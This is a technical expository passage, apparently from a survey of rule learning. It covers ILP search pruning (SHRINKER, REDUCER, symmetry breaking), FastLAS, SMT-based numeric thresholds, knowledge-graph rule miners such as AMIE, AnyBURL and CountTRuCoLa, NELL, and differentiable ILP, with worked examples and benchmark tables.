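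Combo nevertheless did well on its recursive tasks. This is consistent with Cohen's results, which concern programs whose rules may grow without limit, whereas the program for `last` has only seven literals. A worst-case result means that no method is fast on every task of a given kind, but a method may still be fast on particular tasks. If a user caps the number of variables at four, testing a rule over n constants takes at most about n⁴ steps, which theorists count as tractable. Capping rule length makes the number of rules tractable in the same sense, but 2 × 10¹⁶ rules are still too many to test.

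Average cases can be hard as well. Suppose that an example contains L constants, that each relation holds for N of the L² possible pairs, and that the facts are random. A rule with n variables and m conditions then has, on average, this many successful instances:

$$L^n \left(\frac{N}{L^2}\right)^m$$

With 20 constants and four variables, a rule has 160,000 possible instances. If each relation holds for 100 pairs of constants, each condition keeps about a quarter of them. A rule with five conditions keeps about 156 instances and almost certainly covers the example, while one with twelve keeps 0.01 on average and almost certainly doesn't. The sudden change between the two, called a phase transition, happens at eight or nine conditions, where the average falls below 1. Tests are slowest near this point because the program has to try many near misses before it can decide.

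Botta, Giordana, Saitta and Sebag studied the transition's effect on learning in 2003 by running three learners, including FOIL, on several hundred artificial problems. The learners tended to return rules near the transition, wherever the correct rule lay. All three failed to find an accurate rule in one region, and longer rules were sometimes easier to approximate than shorter ones. A top-down learner gets little help from its scores on problems like these, because its first few rules cover every positive and negative example. Real data are usually more regular than random facts, and a learner can exploit regularities such as people having only two parents or lists having only one first element.

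### SHRINKER: using the background facts to remove rules

SHRINKER looks for these regularities before the search begins. Cropper and colleagues define four kinds of pointless rule, none of which can belong to an optimal program:

| Kind | Conditions in the rule | Why the rule is pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | `tail(A,B), tail(B,A)` | no list is the tail of its own tail |
| Implication reducible | `odd(B), int(B)` | every odd number is an integer |
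| Recall reducible | `head(A,B), head(A,C)` | a list has one first element, so B and C are the same |
| Singleton reducible | `len(A,B)`, with B nowhere else | every list has a length |

The method has five steps:

1. SHRINKER builds small templates, such as `P(A,B), Q(B,A)`, starting with the shortest. In the experiments, a template had at most three conditions and six variables.
2. An answer set solver looks for counterexamples in the background facts. With `succ` in place of both P and Q, it looks for two numbers that each come just before the other. If there are none, the combination is unsatisfiable. To test whether `odd` implies `int`, it looks for an odd number that is not an integer. SHRINKER works through the templates in batches until its time runs out.
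3. It counts how many answers each relation can give. The first argument of `succ` never has more than one partner, so a rule never needs both `succ(A,B)` and `succ(A,C)`.
4. It finds relations that always have an answer, such as `len` for lists.
5. It turns its findings into constraints for Popper, which then never generates a rule containing any of the pointless combinations.

A condition that is redundant in one rule may matter in a longer one. In `member(X,L), member(Y,L)`, the second condition adds nothing, since Y could be the same element as X. But if `gt(Y,X)` is added, the list must contain two different numbers. SHRINKER therefore uses an implication to remove longer rules only if every variable in the redundant condition also appears elsewhere in the rule. Cropper and colleagues prove that, with such restrictions, SHRINKER never removes an optimal program.

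The evaluation of SHRINKER covered 419 tasks, including games, visual puzzles and drug data. SHRINKER had 10 seconds and Popper had an hour. With SHRINKER's preprocessing, Popper was significantly faster on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and slower on 18, by about a second on average. The paper's headline figure is a reduction from over 10 hours to 2 seconds. In two runs described in more detail, with a 24-hour limit, the time fell from 6.5 hours to 1 second and from 10 hours to 33 seconds. These figures measure Popper's learning time and exclude preprocessing, which matters more for tasks that were already quick. Several tasks with the same background knowledge can share the preprocessing.

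The game tasks, which come from the collection of 50 games described earlier, show both the gains and the limits. In each task Popper learns one part of a game's rules:

| Game | What Popper had to learn | Popper alone (seconds) | With SHRINKER (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alquerque | whose turn is next | 2,904 | 76 |
| Connect Four, team version | whose turn is next | 1,435 | 19 |
| Connect Four, team version | the players' scores | 3,600 (limit) | 133 |
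| Connect Four, team version | when the game ends | 3,600 (limit) | 3,600 (limit) |
| Connect Four, team version | what each square will contain | 3,600 (limit) | 3,600 (limit) |
| Eight puzzle | what each square will contain | 3,600 (limit) | 695 |
| Checkers | whose turn is next | 3,600 (limit) | 845 |
| Checkers | where the pieces will be | 3,600 (limit) | 3,600 (limit) |
| Free for all | whose turn is next | 1 | 3 |

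Turn-order rules often became much faster to learn, but many of the rules for how a move changes the board still reached the one-hour limit. When Popper reaches the limit, it returns the best program it has found so far, if any, without having proved that no better one exists.

Implications accounted for most of the gain. Removing only rules with implied conditions made 154 tasks faster, compared with 70 for recall, 66 for singletons and 38 for unsatisfiable rules. Giving SHRINKER 100 seconds instead of 10 made little difference overall, helping on 26 tasks and hurting on 27.

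Accuracy rose on 15 tasks and fell on 24, despite the proof. Cropper and colleagues trace most of the losses to a restriction in Popper. In a game called Tiger vs Dogs, Popper had learned a rule that used separate variables for a square's two coordinates, both equal to 3. SHRINKER detected that only one value satisfies the condition "equals 3", so it removed the rule in favour of a shorter one that uses a single variable twice. The proof assumes that the shorter rule is available, but Popper could not learn it because it doesn't allow the same variable twice in one condition.

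SHRINKER also assumes that the background facts are correct and complete. It rejects an implication if it finds a single counterexample, so one wrong fact can make it miss a useful regularity. It cannot yet handle infinite backgrounds, such as arithmetic on continuous values, and the proofs do not cover programs with negation.

### Duplicate rules and useless conditions

Even without pointless rules, a hypothesis space contains many copies of the same rule. These two rules for Zendo both mean that a structure has a small blue piece:

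```
zendo(A) :- piece(A,B), size(B,C), blue(B), small(C).
zendo(A) :- piece(A,C), size(C,B), blue(C), small(B).
```

The two rules differ only in that B and C are swapped. A rule with one variable in its head and eight others can have up to 8! = 40,320 such copies. Removing all of them requires checking whether two rules are the same apart from their variable names. This is at least as hard as checking whether two graphs have the same structure, and no known method for that is fast enough to use on every pair of rules.

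*Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* therefore uses a faster test that removes many of the copies. The test puts the variables in alphabetical order and looks for gaps. In the second rule, `piece(A,C)` skips B. The test allows this only if B appears in a condition that comes earlier when the conditions are sorted alphabetically by their variables. The only two-argument condition containing B is `size(C,B)`. Its variables, sorted, are B and C, which come after A and C, so the test rejects the rule. The first rule has no gaps and passes. The researchers prove that at least one copy of every rule passes, so the learner loses only duplicates.

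On one train-classification task, they measured how long Popper spent generating candidates as they allowed more variables:

| Variables allowed | Without symmetry breaking (seconds) | With symmetry breaking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,411 | 7 |
| 9 | 3,600 (limit) | 17 |

The gains in total learning time are smaller because it also includes testing. Learning was significantly faster on 128 of 449 tasks, by about six minutes on average, and slower on 12, by about three minutes.

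Another way to save time is to look for redundancy during the search, when the examples are also available. Cropper and Cerna (2025), in *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, present a version of Popper called REDUCER. Suppose that a property holds for 5 and 7 but not for 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9, and REDUCER generates this rule:

```
f(A) :- odd(A), lt(A,10).
```

Being odd doesn't imply being less than 10, so SHRINKER would keep the rule. But every negative example is less than 10, so the second condition cannot exclude any of them. REDUCER detects this by deleting the condition and checking whether the rule still covers the same negative examples. If it does, the shorter rule is at least as good, so REDUCER rules out the longer one and every rule that adds conditions to it. Like SHRINKER, REDUCER also removes implied conditions and does not prune rules that take part in recursion.

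REDUCER was faster than Popper on 96 of 449 tasks, by 28 minutes on average, and slower on 4. The checks took about 2% of the total time on average, but 80% on one task. For the rules about legal moves in the eight puzzle, REDUCER finished in 12 seconds, while Popper had not finished after an hour. In SHRINKER's experiments, Popper alone took only 349 seconds on the task of the same name. Popper's running time evidently depends on its version and settings, so comparing speed-ups across the papers, or multiplying them together, would be misleading.

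### Building rules from the examples

SHRINKER and REDUCER remove rules from a large space, whereas FastLAS, the relative of ILASP that learns answer set programs, never builds that space. It constructs a small set of candidate rules from each example in turn (D'Asaro, 2026, *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*). The number of candidates therefore depends on what the examples require, not on everything the vocabulary could express.

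D'Asaro illustrates this with a toy vocabulary in which something flies depending on whether it has wings or is a penguin. ILASP lists ten candidate rules, while FastLAS, given one example, lists only `flies(V0) :- bird(V0)`. About half of ILASP's ten are constraints, which FastLAS cannot learn, so the comparison exaggerates the reduction, and it doesn't measure speed.

FastLAS is designed for tasks with tens of thousands of examples. To handle that many, it gives up some of ILASP's generality, including recursion and learned preferences. It has two algorithms. The faster one assumes that the examples directly mention the predicate to be learned. The slower one can learn a predicate that the examples mention only indirectly, like `parent` in the grandfather problem. Users can define which program is best by assigning costs to rules and, as in ILASP, can attach penalties to examples.

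### Numbers

Numeric thresholds cause a separate problem, because the possible values never run out. Suppose that temperatures of 18, 21 and 25 degrees are safe, while 12 and 31 are not. A reasonable rule is:

```
safe(X) :- temperature(X,T), T >= 15, T =< 28.
```

Progol and Aleph build a bottom clause from one example. If they start with the reading of 21, the clause contains no other temperature, and neither "at least 21" nor "at most 21" covers all three safe readings. A learner has to use all the examples together to choose the bounds. The permitted values can be listed in advance, but this takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 values give about 500,000 pairs of lower and upper bounds. Aleph has an option to delay choosing a number until the data are available, but this option handles each numeric condition separately, so it cannot learn both bounds at once.

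Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers are designed for this part of the problem. They find values that satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetic constraints. NUMSYNTH combines an SMT solver with Popper's search. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) instead connects the ILP system PyGol to the SMT solver Z3. PyGol proposes a rule with blanks for the numbers, such as "the temperature is at least _ and at most _". Z3 fills in the blanks so that the rule covers every positive example and as few negative ones as possible. The system then scores the completed rules and adds the best to the background knowledge for the next round.

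Upreti and Belle compared the two systems on artificial tasks about regions of space:

| Region to learn | NUMSYNTH | PyGol with Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 100% in 2 s | 91% in 2 s |
| One side of a line | 100% in 5 s | 94% in 4 s |
| One side of a plane | 100% in 365 s | 94% in 37 s |
| Several such conditions in three dimensions | 100% in 4 s | 84% in 18 s |
| Interval in three dimensions | timed out | 81% in 58 s |
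| Mixed conditions in three dimensions | timed out | 78% in 68 s |

NUMSYNTH was more accurate whenever it finished. PyGol with Z3 can express more kinds of rules, including comparisons between two variables and curved boundaries. It learned to tell whether a point lies in a circle with 91% accuracy in about a minute, and whether a point lies in a crescent with 93% accuracy in about 21 minutes. On a task that needed both an invented predicate and a threshold, adding Z3 raised accuracy from 48% to 83%.

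These results show that the approach works on small artificial problems, but Upreti and Belle call it an initial and highly limited exploration, and somebody still has to write the small hypothesis space by hand. The approach is also sensitive to noise because Z3 must cover every positive example. One reading of 90 degrees wrongly labelled as safe would push the upper bound to at least 90.

### Many examples or long programs

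Current systems can learn short rules from tens of thousands of examples, as ILASP did with the data on meetings after researchers restricted its hypothesis space. FastLAS is designed for the same scale but doesn't list every possible rule. Specialized miners can handle millions of facts, mostly because they search only for short rules over relations with one or two arguments.

Long programs are feasible to learn when they divide into short rules that a learner can find separately. Combo's 61-literal program averaged only about six literals per rule. A single rule that needs many conditions at once is much harder to learn, and so is a program whose rules depend on each other. The SHRINKER experiments allowed Popper up to ten conditions and six variables per rule, but it often failed to search that whole space within an hour.

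The game tasks combine these difficulties, and a learner often has to describe a whole board using only low-level relations. Cropper and Cerna report that Popper and REDUCER both average 85% accuracy on these tasks, with REDUCER taking less time, while Aleph averages 57%. ASPSYNTH, which lists every rule in advance and therefore had to stop at four literals per rule, averaged 68%. An accuracy of 85% is too low for simulating a game, because a mistake about one square carries over into every later position.

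## Mining rules from large knowledge graphs

The learners described so far start from examples labelled positive or negative. A knowledge graph has no such labels. It records only true facts, and many true facts are missing from it. Freebase, a graph of general knowledge, holds more than 300 million facts about some 86 million entities. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues pointed out in *AMIE* in 2013 that early ILP systems cannot handle this much data. Some of these systems, such as FOIL, also rely on counterexamples, which knowledge graphs do not contain.

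An ILP system usually searches for a small program that defines one relation, while a rule miner searches for all the rules, about any relation, that are right often enough to be useful. Most of these rules have exceptions. People use them mainly for link prediction, which means filling gaps in the graph such as `bornIn(curie,?)`.

### Scoring a rule without counterexamples

Married people usually live in the same place, which suggests this rule:

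```
lives_in(Y,Z) :- married_to(X,Y), lives_in(X,Z).
```

Suppose a rule that predicts where people live makes 100 predictions. The graph already contains 40 of them. For another 20, the graph lists a different residence for the person, and for the last 40 it lists no residence. The rule's support is the number of its predictions that the graph contains, which is 40 here.

Standard confidence divides the support by the number of predictions, which gives 40/100 = 0.40. It relies on the closed-world assumption, so the rule's 40 predictions about people with no recorded residence count as errors, even though those predictions are what make the rule useful.

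AMIE, the miner that Galárraga and colleagues built, relies on a partial completeness assumption instead: if the graph gives at least one residence for a person, it gives all of them. The 20 conflicting predictions then count as errors, and the 40 about people with no known residence do not count at all. The rule's partial-completeness confidence is 40/60, or 0.67. If B(y,z) means that the body of the rule holds for y and z, and h is the relation in the head, the two measures are

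$$\text{conf} = \frac{\#\{(y,z): B(y,z) \wedge h(y,z)\}}{\#\{(y,z): B(y,z)\}}, \qquad \text{conf}_{\text{pca}} = \frac{\#\{(y,z): B(y,z) \wedge h(y,z)\}}{\#\{(y,z): B(y,z) \wedge \exists z'\, h(y,z')\}}$$

Neither figure measures the rule's actual accuracy. If the 20 conflicting predictions are all wrong, between 40 and 80 of the 100 are right. The estimate of 0.67 is good only if people without a recorded residence resemble people with one, which is doubtful if, for example, editors add residences for famous people first.

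The assumption works well for relations that have one value per subject, such as birthplace, and less well for those that can have several, such as languages spoken. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) describes a small graph that lists French as a language of Emmanuel Macron but omits English. The rule that people who work for the EU speak English is then counted as wrong about Macron, although he does speak English. Friendships and co-authorships cause the same problem. AMIE reduces it by applying the assumption in the direction that has fewer values. For example, it treats the list of a person's residences as complete, but not the list of a city's residents.

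The assumption can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. For example, the rule that people who share an address are married is wrong about housemates who have never married, but the graph gives no spouse for them, so those errors do not count. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) addresses the underlying problem by adapting AMIE to learn where a graph is complete, though this requires examples of complete entries.

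### AMIE's search

AMIE works top-down and keeps a queue of rules to extend. It arrives at the rule about spouses as follows:

1. It starts with the head `lives_in(Y,Z)` and no conditions.
2. It adds a condition with a new variable, `married_to(X,Y)`. X and Z each appear only once, so AMIE keeps this rule for extension but does not report it.
3. It adds a condition that uses only existing variables, `lives_in(X,Z)`. Every variable now appears at least twice, and AMIE reports the rule if its confidence is high enough.

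AMIE tries every permitted condition at each step. It can also add conditions that contain a particular entity, such as `lives_in(X,paris)`, but this option is off by default because it greatly enlarges the search.

To prune the search, AMIE uses head coverage, which is the support divided by the number of facts in the head relation. If the graph records 2,000 residences, the rule about spouses has a head coverage of 40/2,000, or 2%. Adding a condition cannot raise this figure, so when a rule falls below 1%, AMIE drops it and all its extensions. By default, it also limits rules to three atoms, counting the head, and requires a confidence of at least 0.1. A longer rule must have a higher confidence than the shorter rules it extends. AMIE has no covering loop, so it can report several rules that explain the same facts.

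On YAGO2, a graph of about a million facts, the first version of AMIE was at least 1,000 times faster than Aleph and another older ILP system, according to Ławrynowicz and colleagues. The current version, AMIE 3, saves more time by no longer counting a rule's predictions once there are too many for the rule to reach the minimum confidence. For example, if a rule has a support of 40 and the minimum confidence is 0.1, AMIE 3 stops counting once the number of predictions passes 400. It also chooses which variable in the head to fill in first. For a few rules, the wrong choice means that a count that could take less than ten seconds takes hours or days. These rules have conditions such as "X and Y have the same gender", which link almost everyone to half of everyone else.

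*Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3* (Lajus, Galárraga and Suchanek, 2020) compares AMIE 3 with two other miners built for large graphs, Ontological Pathfinding and RuDiK. On a version of YAGO, AMIE 3 finished in under two minutes, about 90 times faster than Ontological Pathfinding and over 20 times faster than RuDiK. On a 2019 copy of Wikidata, RuDiK took 23 hours and failed on the 22 largest relations, which hold 84% of the facts. AMIE 3 covered all the relations in less time, but used nearly all of the machine's 500 GB of memory. It found, for example, that a place in a region is in the same country as the region, a rule with a support of over 7 million and a confidence above 99%.

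AMIE 3 finds every rule that meets its thresholds, which takes a very long time when the thresholds are loose. In tests by the team behind AnyBURL, a rival system, allowing rules to have three conditions instead of two raised AMIE 3's learning time on a graph of 483,000 facts from about a minute to almost ten hours. When the team also allowed rules that mention particular entities, AMIE 3 did not finish within 24 hours on three of four graphs.

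### AnyBURL's random walks

AnyBURL does not try to find every rule. It samples paths through the graph, turns them into rules and stops when its time runs out. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, illustrate the method with Ed, who lives in the Netherlands and speaks Dutch:

1. AnyBURL picks a fact, `speaks(ed,dutch)`.
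2. It walks at random from one end of the fact. Here it follows `lives(ed,netherlands)` and then `language(netherlands,dutch)`, which leads to the other end.
3. It replaces the entities on the path with variables:

```
speaks(X,Y) :- lives(X,A), language(A,Y).
```

4. It estimates the rule's confidence on a sample and keeps the rule if it passes some low thresholds.

From the same path, AnyBURL also makes one version of the rule in which Ed stays fixed and one in which Dutch does. If the walk stops at the Netherlands, the path gives two different rules:

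```
speaks(X,dutch) :- lives(X,netherlands).
speaks(X,dutch) :- lives(X,A).
```

The first rule is useful even alongside the general rule about official languages, because the graph may not list a country's official language and because some countries fit the general rule better than others. The second rule is a crude guess with low confidence, but it lets AnyBURL make predictions about people to whom no better rule applies.

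AnyBURL estimates a rule's confidence from a sample, which can be biased or too small. An early version explored one branch of the graph exhaustively before trying the next. If that branch passed through a heavily connected entity such as `female`, a rule about people in general could be scored on women alone. The current version samples more evenly. It also divides the number of correct predictions by the total number of predictions plus 5, so a rule with two correct predictions out of two gets 2/7, or 0.29, instead of 1.

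Another correction concerns rules that are true for a trivial reason:

```
married(X,Y) :- son(X,A), son(B,A), spouse(B,Y).
```

A rule might predict that if X and B have the same son, X is married to B's spouse. If X and B can be the same person, the rule also covers trivial cases in which it predicts only that X is married to X's spouse. These cases give the rule a misleadingly high confidence, so AnyBURL requires different variables to stand for different entities. In an experiment on WN18, a set of facts about English words, Meilicke and colleagues learned 2,004 rules without this requirement. When they imposed it, only 215 still met the thresholds, and the share of test questions on which the top-ranked answer was correct rose from 74% to 94%.

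AnyBURL also has to divide its time between short and long paths. Every couple of seconds it reassigns its processor threads, giving more to the kinds of path that have recently produced new rules with high support and confidence. Most of the benefit of running it comes early. On YAGO3-10, a graph of about a million facts, the correct answer was among the top ten for 68.6% of questions after 200 seconds of learning, and another 800 seconds added only 0.4 percentage points.

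### When several rules predict the same fact

Suppose that a general rule about official languages has a confidence of 0.8, that a rule about people in Germany has 0.95, and that both predict that Fritz speaks German. AnyBURL scores the prediction 0.95, the higher of the two, and uses the next-best rule only to break ties. A common alternative, called noisy-or, treats the rules as independent pieces of evidence:

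$$1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i)$$

For Fritz, noisy-or gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. But both rules depend on the fact that Fritz lives in Germany, so noisy-or counts the same evidence twice. Treating the two rules about erin's happiness as independent had the same problem.

Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *CountTRuCoLa*, compared three ways of combining rule scores on a dataset of political events. When they took the maximum, the top-ranked answers had an average score of 0.27, which was too low, since 33% of them were right. Noisy-or over the best 100 rules raised the average score to 0.57, but only 34% were right. Their compromise uses only the ten best rules and multiplies each successive score by a further 0.8 before combining them. The average score was then 0.42, still too high, but 36% of the answers were right, the most of the three methods.

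### Rules against embeddings

Most research on link prediction uses embedding models, which represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers, trained so that a formula gives true facts high scores. To compare these models with rule miners, researchers hide some facts and turn each into two questions, such as `speaks(ed,?)` and `speaks(?,dutch)`. Each system ranks possible answers, and the researchers remove other known correct answers so that they do not lower the hidden answer's rank. The usual summary is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the hidden answer's rank. If the hidden answers to three questions rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53.

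The largest comparison appears in *Anytime bottom-up rule learning for large-scale knowledge graph completion*, by Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2023). The times for AnyBURL cover loading, learning and answering the test questions:

| Graph | Facts | AnyBURL's rules | AnyBURL's time | AnyBURL's MRR | AMIE 3's best MRR | Best embedding-based MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 483,000 | 2.2 million | 10 minutes | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.848 (over 10 hours) |
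| YAGO3-10 | 1.1 million | 4.1 million | 20 minutes | 0.565 | 0.405 | 0.576 (over 20 hours) |
| Wikidata5M | 20.6 million | 4.3 million | 4.8 hours | 0.353 | 0.202 | 0.336 (about 10 days) |
| Freebase | 338.6 million | 3.2 million | 3.4 hours | 0.711 | not finished in 24 hours | 0.678 (about 9 hours or more) |

AnyBURL was slightly behind the embedding models on the two smaller graphs, where other researchers have reported embedding results of up to 0.86 and 0.58, and ahead on the two larger ones. The times are only a rough guide because they come from different machines, only some of the embedding times include a search for good settings, and none includes the time to answer questions. AnyBURL ran on ordinary processors, but its Freebase server had a terabyte of memory. The embedding models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table does not show which approach is ahead now.

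The high scores on FB15k partly reflect a flaw in the benchmark. Many hidden facts repeat a visible one in another form, so a rule as simple as "if X is above Y, Y is below X" can recover them. FB15k-237 and WN18RR, versions of FB15k and WN18 with most of this redundancy removed, are also common benchmarks for neural rule learners. AnyBURL had an MRR of 0.332 on FB15k-237 in the newest tests, reported in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026).

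Eiter and colleagues wanted to know how many of AnyBURL's rules do useful work. They ran it for up to an hour and then kept only the rules that ranked highest by support or by partial-completeness confidence:

| Graph | All rules | Top 10% by support | Top 1% by support | Top 1% by partial-completeness confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.496 | 0.491 | 0.483 | 0.058 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.295 | 0.092 |
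| CoDEx-M | 0.320 | 0.318 | 0.311 | 0.194 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.566 | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.407 |

Most of the rules add very little. On WN18RR, 64 rules chosen by support from about 70,000 reached an MRR of 0.418. Stopping AnyBURL early is a poor way to get a small set, because good rules can take a while to find. On YAGO3-10, the first 2,700 or so rules it found scored 0.055, while the same number chosen from the full hour's output scored 0.461. With about 16,000 rules, the difference almost disappeared.

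The poor results in the last column of the table come from using AMIE's confidence measure alone. On WN18RR, the rules with the highest partial-completeness confidence produced the correct answer for only 6% of the questions, with an MRR of 0.93 on those questions. The rules with the most support produced the correct answer for 72%, with an MRR of 0.67 on those. Confidence identifies rules that are reliable when they apply, but many of these apply to only a handful of cases. AMIE avoids this problem by first setting a minimum head coverage.

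### Forecasting facts that change

All these graphs treat facts as permanent, but people move house and governments change partners. A temporal knowledge graph attaches a time to each fact, and the task is to predict facts at a later time. CountTRuCoLa, the system from Gastinger and colleagues, does this with very simple rules, such as:

```
consult(X,Y,later) :- intends_to_meet(X,Y,earlier).
```

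No rule has more than one condition. Some mention particular entities, and others have no condition at all and only record how common an answer is, for instance how often Kim eats pizza. Instead of a fixed confidence, a rule with a condition has one that depends on d, the number of time steps since the condition last held:

$$f(d) = \frac{\alpha}{1+\varphi}\left(2^{-\lambda(d-1)} + \varphi\right)$$

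Here α is the confidence after one step, λ sets how fast it falls, and φ sets the level at which it stops falling. With α = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and φ = 0, the confidence is 0.5 after one day and 0.25 after eleven. A second term adjusts the confidence for how often the condition has held recently. CountTRuCoLa fits these numbers separately for each rule, using past cases where its prediction did or did not come true.

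Gastinger and colleagues compared it with 13 other methods on nine datasets, though not every method had results on every dataset:

| Dataset | Training facts | Rules | Total time | CountTRuCoLa's MRR | Best other MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 75,000 | 53,553 | 14 minutes | 0.450 | 0.461 |
| YAGO | 162,000 | 8,140 | 3 minutes | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| ICEWS18 | 373,000 | 1,010,307 | 5.9 hours | 0.328 | 0.352 |
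| smallpedia | 388,000 | 1,221 | 5 minutes | 0.644 | 0.612 |
| WIKI | 539,000 | 350 | 2 minutes | 0.827 | 0.832 |
| polecat | 1.2 million | 1,024 | 3.8 hours | 0.256 | 0.287 |
| GDELT | 1.7 million | 134,574 | 6.1 hours | 0.238 | 0.245 |
| wikidata | 7.0 million | 12,050 | 12 hours | 0.609 | 0.535 |
| icews | 10.9 million | 167,670 | 77 hours | 0.214 | 0.211 |

CountTRuCoLa came first or tied for first on four datasets. Its strongest rival, a neural system called CognTKE, did better on four others but ran out of memory on the three largest. On polecat, CognTKE took 116 hours with a graphics processor, while CountTRuCoLa took less than four without one. Besides CountTRuCoLa, the only method to finish on all nine datasets was a simple heuristic that predicts that past links will recur.

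Some of these datasets require little reasoning. On WIKI, rules that only predict that a fact will hold again scored as well as the whole system. Letting a rule's confidence change with time mattered more. With fixed confidences, the MRR fell from 0.826 to 0.680 on WIKI and from 0.450 to 0.399 on ICEWS14. Longer rules help on some datasets. When Gastinger and colleagues restricted TLogic, an older system, to one condition per rule, its MRR fell from 0.425 to 0.407 on ICEWS14 but hardly changed on YAGO and GDELT.

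### What the miners leave out

Rule miners reach this scale by searching a much narrower space than Popper or ILASP. AMIE normally allows two conditions per rule. In the large comparison, AnyBURL allowed three if they formed a path between the two entities in the predicted fact, and only one otherwise, because allowing a second would have produced too many rules to fit in memory. Neither miner invents predicates. Relations take two arguments, plus a time in temporal graphs, so a fact such as "Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Becquerel" has to be split into several facts.

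Both can find a rule whose head relation also appears in its body, such as:

```
reachable(X,Y) :- reachable(X,A), reachable(A,Y).
```

In link prediction, however, AnyBURL applies its rules only to stored facts, not to its own conclusions. The section on noise used the example of a one-way road through ten towns. If only the nine links between neighbours are stored as `reachable` facts, the rule adds the eight pairs of towns that are two links apart and misses the other 28 reachable pairs. A recursive logic program would derive all 36.

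Unlike MaxSynth, which scores whole programs, the miners score each rule separately. They can produce too many rules for a person to review, though each one is easy to read. On Nations, a graph with only 14 entities and 1,592 training facts, AnyBURL produced about 30 million rules.

### A knowledge base that extends itself

Reviewing predictions matters if they will be added to the graph. Ławrynowicz and colleagues report that only about 30% to 40% of the predictions from AMIE's rules on YAGO2 were correct. They give a figure of 85% for new facts from RuDiK, which also learns rules for detecting errors. Even at that rate, adding every prediction would introduce about one false fact for every six true ones, and the false facts would then be used as evidence for later rules.

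The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, was an early attempt to manage this cycle. NELL read web pages continuously, beginning with a hand-made list of categories and relations and a few examples of each. One of the several components that proposed new facts was similar to FOIL. It learned rules from the facts collected so far and used them to infer more. Since one bad rule could produce many false facts, a person spent a few minutes checking the new rules after every ten rounds of reading.

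In its first 67 days, NELL collected about 242,000 facts, of which its developers estimated 74% were correct. That figure covers the output of all its components, most of which had no check like the one on rules. Estimated accuracy fell from 90% in the first third of the run to 57% in the last. Checking the rules was not enough to keep errors out of the knowledge base, because even a sound rule can produce false conclusions from false facts.

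## Learning rules by gradient descent

Popper, AMIE and AnyBURL either keep or discard each rule. Neural networks instead start with random numbers, called weights, and repeatedly move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. This method, gradient descent, can't work on a yes-or-no choice, because such a choice can't change by a small amount. Differentiable rule learners therefore make the choice gradual by attaching adjustable weights to the possible rules and giving every atom a truth value between 0 and 1.

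### One update on the lego problem

The logic also has to work on numbers. A common choice for "and" and "or" is

$$x \text{ and } y = xy, \qquad x \text{ or } y = x + y - xy$$

If x and y are 0 or 1, these agree with ordinary logic. If x is 0.9 and y is 0.8, as for erin's job and liking for lego, "and" gives 0.72 and "or" gives 0.98.

Suppose that a learner has two candidate rules for the lego problem:

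```
r1:  happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
r2:  happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A).
```

Their weights, w₁ and w₂, both start at 0. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{w_1}}{e^{w_1}+e^{w_2}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{e^{w_2}}{e^{w_1}+e^{w_2}}$$

Both probabilities start at 0.5. The prediction for a person is the average of what the two rules conclude, weighted by these probabilities. Alice correctly gets 1, because both rules cover her, and bob and dave correctly get 0. Claire gets 0.5, because only r2 covers her, but should get 0.

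The penalty for claire is the cross-entropy that Propper also uses, −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.69. Its derivative is −0.5 with respect to w₁ and 0.5 with respect to w₂, so an update with step size 1 sets w₁ to 0.5 and w₂ to −0.5. The probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and claire's penalty falls to 0.31. Another update raises p₁ to 0.82, and after many more it is close to 1.

Now suppose there are eight people like claire, and one of them is wrongly labelled "happy". Popper would have to reject r1 for missing a positive example. Here the total penalty is lowest when p₂, the probability of r2, is 1/8, so r1 still has a probability of 0.875.

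### Differentiable ILP

Evans and Grefenstette (2018), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, applied this idea to whole programs, including recursive ones with invented predicates. Their system, ∂ILP, needs a template for each rule. The template sets how many extra variables the body may have and whether the body may use the predicates the system is learning. Every rule has exactly two conditions and no constants, and every predicate has at most two rules.

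In one example, the background facts are three links, from a to b, b to c and c to d, and the task is to learn which points are reachable from which. One template allows 8 rules and the other allows 58. Because the two rules have to work together, ∂ILP gives a weight to each of the 8 × 58 = 464 pairs. The correct pair is:

```
reachable(X,Y) :- link(X,Y).
reachable(X,Y) :- link(X,Z), reachable(Z,Y).
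```

Training repeats these steps:

1. ∂ILP gives each background fact the value 1 and every other atom the value 0.
2. It applies all 464 pairs of rules. For each rule, it multiplies the values of the two conditions. If several choices of Z are possible, it takes the largest product.
3. It averages the conclusions of the pairs, weighted by their probabilities, and adds them to the existing values with the soft "or".
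4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Three rounds are enough to get from a to d.
5. It compares the results with the labels and adjusts the weights.

After 6,000 updates, ∂ILP reports every rule with a probability above 0.1.

How well this works depends on the function used for "and". If the function is the smaller of x and y, the correction reaches only the smaller value. If it is max(0, x + y − 1), another standard choice, no correction reaches either value when x + y is below 1. Evans and Grefenstette ran ∂ILP from 200 random starts with each function. It learned `grandparent` from 96.5% of the starts with the product xy, 61% with the minimum and none with max(0, x + y − 1).

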